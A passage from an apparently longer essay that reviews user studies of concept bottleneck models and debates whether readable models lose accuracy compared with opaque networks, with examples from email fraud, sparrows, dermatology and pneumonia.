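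Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, based on what people said they preferred. When offered explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, 82 per cent chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6 per cent chose 64. Performance hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts, and nobody in the study tried to use more. Even so, a person seems unlikely to check all 112 concepts in Koh and colleagues' bird model for every photograph.

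### Concept models tested with people

Koh and colleagues only simulated a radiologist who corrects a model's concepts. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, September 2026) analysed the decisions of 705 lay people, making it much larger than earlier tests with real people. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, 342 decided which of two species of sparrow was in a photograph. Each person judged ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them. The model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for the emails and "striped chest" for the birds.

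The researchers assigned people at random to four kinds of support. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

| Support | Emails (%) | Sparrows (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| The model's answer | 81 | 79 |
| The answer and the concepts | 83 | 82 |
| The answer and concepts that people could change | 83 | 83 |

Seeing the concepts raised people's accuracy by two to four percentage points over seeing the answer alone, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The one encouraging result was for emails the model got wrong, where people decided correctly 68 per cent of the time if they saw the concepts and 55 per cent if they saw only the answer. This is the reverse of what happened with the flats, perhaps because a list of six words is easier to take in than a formula. However, the difference was only just significant (p = 0.047), and there was no comparable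 result for the sparrows.

More than a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. When the researchers left them out, accuracy on the sparrows rose to 86 per cent, significantly higher than with the answer alone (p = 0.049). But the people who remained may have been trying harder, while the comparison group still included people who made less effort. Bogani and colleagues reply that leaving out the same kind of people made no difference with the emails. This partly addresses the concern, though effort may matter more for telling sparrows apart than for judging an email.

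People mostly used the controls as intended. With the sparrows, they changed 33 per cent of the wrong concepts and 5 per cent of the right ones. They missed the other wrong concepts even though the researchers had chosen photographs in which every feature was clearly visible. Koh and colleagues' simulation did not account for such oversights.

There is much less evidence from clinicians. Furby and colleagues asked 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology to judge ten photographs each, using a concept model that was right about 70 per cent of them. All 12 could see and change the concepts, and half also saw saliency maps. The clinicians were right 78.3 per cent of the time, but no group worked alone or with an ordinary network, so the study cannot show whether the concepts helped. Only 14 of the clinicians' 93 changes to the concepts altered the model's diagnosis.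 Their changes often made the concepts more accurate without improving the diagnoses. The model apparently weighted the concepts differently than a dermatologist would.

For photographs where clinicians changed a concept, they had agreed with the model's original diagnosis 65.6 per cent of the time, compared with 81.8 per cent where they changed nothing. Furby and colleagues suggest that using the controls brought the clinicians' trust into line with the model's accuracy of 70 per cent. A simpler explanation is that clinicians tend to use the controls when they already think the model is wrong.

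Some groups of Blackjack players saw no explanations. With a nearly perfect model, people who saw only its advice chose the recommended textbook move 84.6 per cent of the time, compared with 91.0 per cent for people who also saw its concepts. With a worse model, the figures were 78.1 and 81.4 per cent. Across both models, the difference was significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.042), although the paper's abstract reports no significant gain in accuracy. The gain may well be due to chance, because each group had only 13 people, and people who could also change the concepts they saw scored only 83 to 87 per cent with the nearly perfect model.

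Bogani and colleagues found only one other study that measured how well people perform with such explanations, by Devleena Das and colleagues in 2023. It reported that concepts helped people improve at two game-like tasks, with 15 people per group. These experiments all tested concepts, not hybrids that decide by logic, such as DeepProbLog, or that show a solver's derivation. The hope that people can follow such hybrids therefore rests mainly on the steps looking easy to follow.

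Researchers are interested in explanation despite this lack of testing. In a systematic review of neuro-symbolic research from 2020 to 2024, Colelough and Regli (2025) examined 167 papers that came with code and found that 28 per cent, or about 47, addressed explainability and trustworthiness. They still list explainability among the field's significant gaps. The 28 per cent counts papers by topic, so it can include papers that never tested an explanation on people. The share that did test one has not been established.

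### Whether readable models are less accurate

In Bogani and colleagues' experiments, participants who saw only an answer got it from the same concept model as everyone else. This is the right way to isolate the effect of the concepts, but comparing concept models with ordinary networks this way means assuming that an ordinary network would have been no more accurate. If doctors' accuracy rises by three percentage points because they can read the model, but falls by five because the readable model is worse, the hospital is better off with the ordinary network.

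Rudin argues that serious decisions should rely on readable models instead of networks with explanations added. She says simple models often do about as well as complex ones on properly prepared, structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of patients' ages, diagnoses and test results. One of her examples is a short list of rules for predicting whether a person will be arrested again. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. On records from Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS.

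Results like this are to be expected when outcomes are hard to predict. Whether someone is arrested again depends partly on luck and on facts missing from any dataset, so even the best possible model makes many mistakes. Many quite different models will then be almost as accurate as the best one, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024), a paper on what doctors need from explanations, accepts this argument and cites work by Lesia Semenova and colleagues for it. Rudin co-wrote that work, so it isn't independent support. *Clinicians' Voice* recommends starting with a readable model and moving to an opaque one only if it performs sufficiently better.

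For the flats, the two-feature and eight-feature formulas were almost equally accurate, which shows how little extra features can add. But both formulas were simple, so they don't show how a network would have done. In the Pittsburgh pneumonia project in the 1990s, a neural network ranked patients by risk much better than logistic regression did, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues reached about 0.86 on pneumonia records with a model that adds up one curve for each feature and a small table for some pairs of features. A doctor can look at each curve, and the one for asthma would reveal the dangerous rule. The simplest kind of readable model was therefore less accurate than the network, and researchers needed roughly two decades to build a readable model that matched it. A team with less time or skill may still have to give up some accuracy for readability.

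Rudin's claim does not extend easily to images, because a single pixel has no meaning that a simple rule could use. Something, usually a network, must first turn the pixels into features. Rudin's own group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with typical parts from the training data, but a network still computes the similarity. Whether concept models lose accuracy depends on the task. Koh and colleagues' models graded knees as well as an ordinary network did, but made more mistakes identifying birds.

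Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest why birds are harder. They found that networks often have more difficulty learning concepts than learning the classes those concepts are supposed to explain. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median score was 2.3 for the bird concepts and 65.9 for the species. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the species scores came from a network trained on those species, while the concept scores came from a simple model added to a general-purpose network. But if "crested head" is harder to detect than "Savannah sparrow", a model that must detect the crest to identify the species will make avoidable mistakes.

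Keeping the list of concepts short enough for people to read may reduce accuracy further. Bogani and colleagues' model used six concepts to choose between two bird species and was right 81.4 per cent of the time, while Koh and colleagues' models did almost as well choosing among 200 species with 112 concepts. The short list isn't the only reason for the errors of Bogani and colleagues' model, because they picked two species that are fairly hard to tell apart and had only 51 photographs to train the final step. Still, six yes-or-no concepts can distinguish at most 64 kinds of bird, even if the model identifies every concept correctly.

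For language, the answer depends on how narrow the task is. Bogani and colleagues' model used six concepts to tell fraudulent emails from legitimate ones with 92.3 per cent accuracy. That may be good enough for some uses, though they didn't report how an ordinary network would have done on the same emails. Nobody has drawn up a list of concepts that would let a readable model translate a novel or answer any question a user types. No readable model has similar ability to a language model at these broader tasks, so Rudin's claim can't yet be tested on them.
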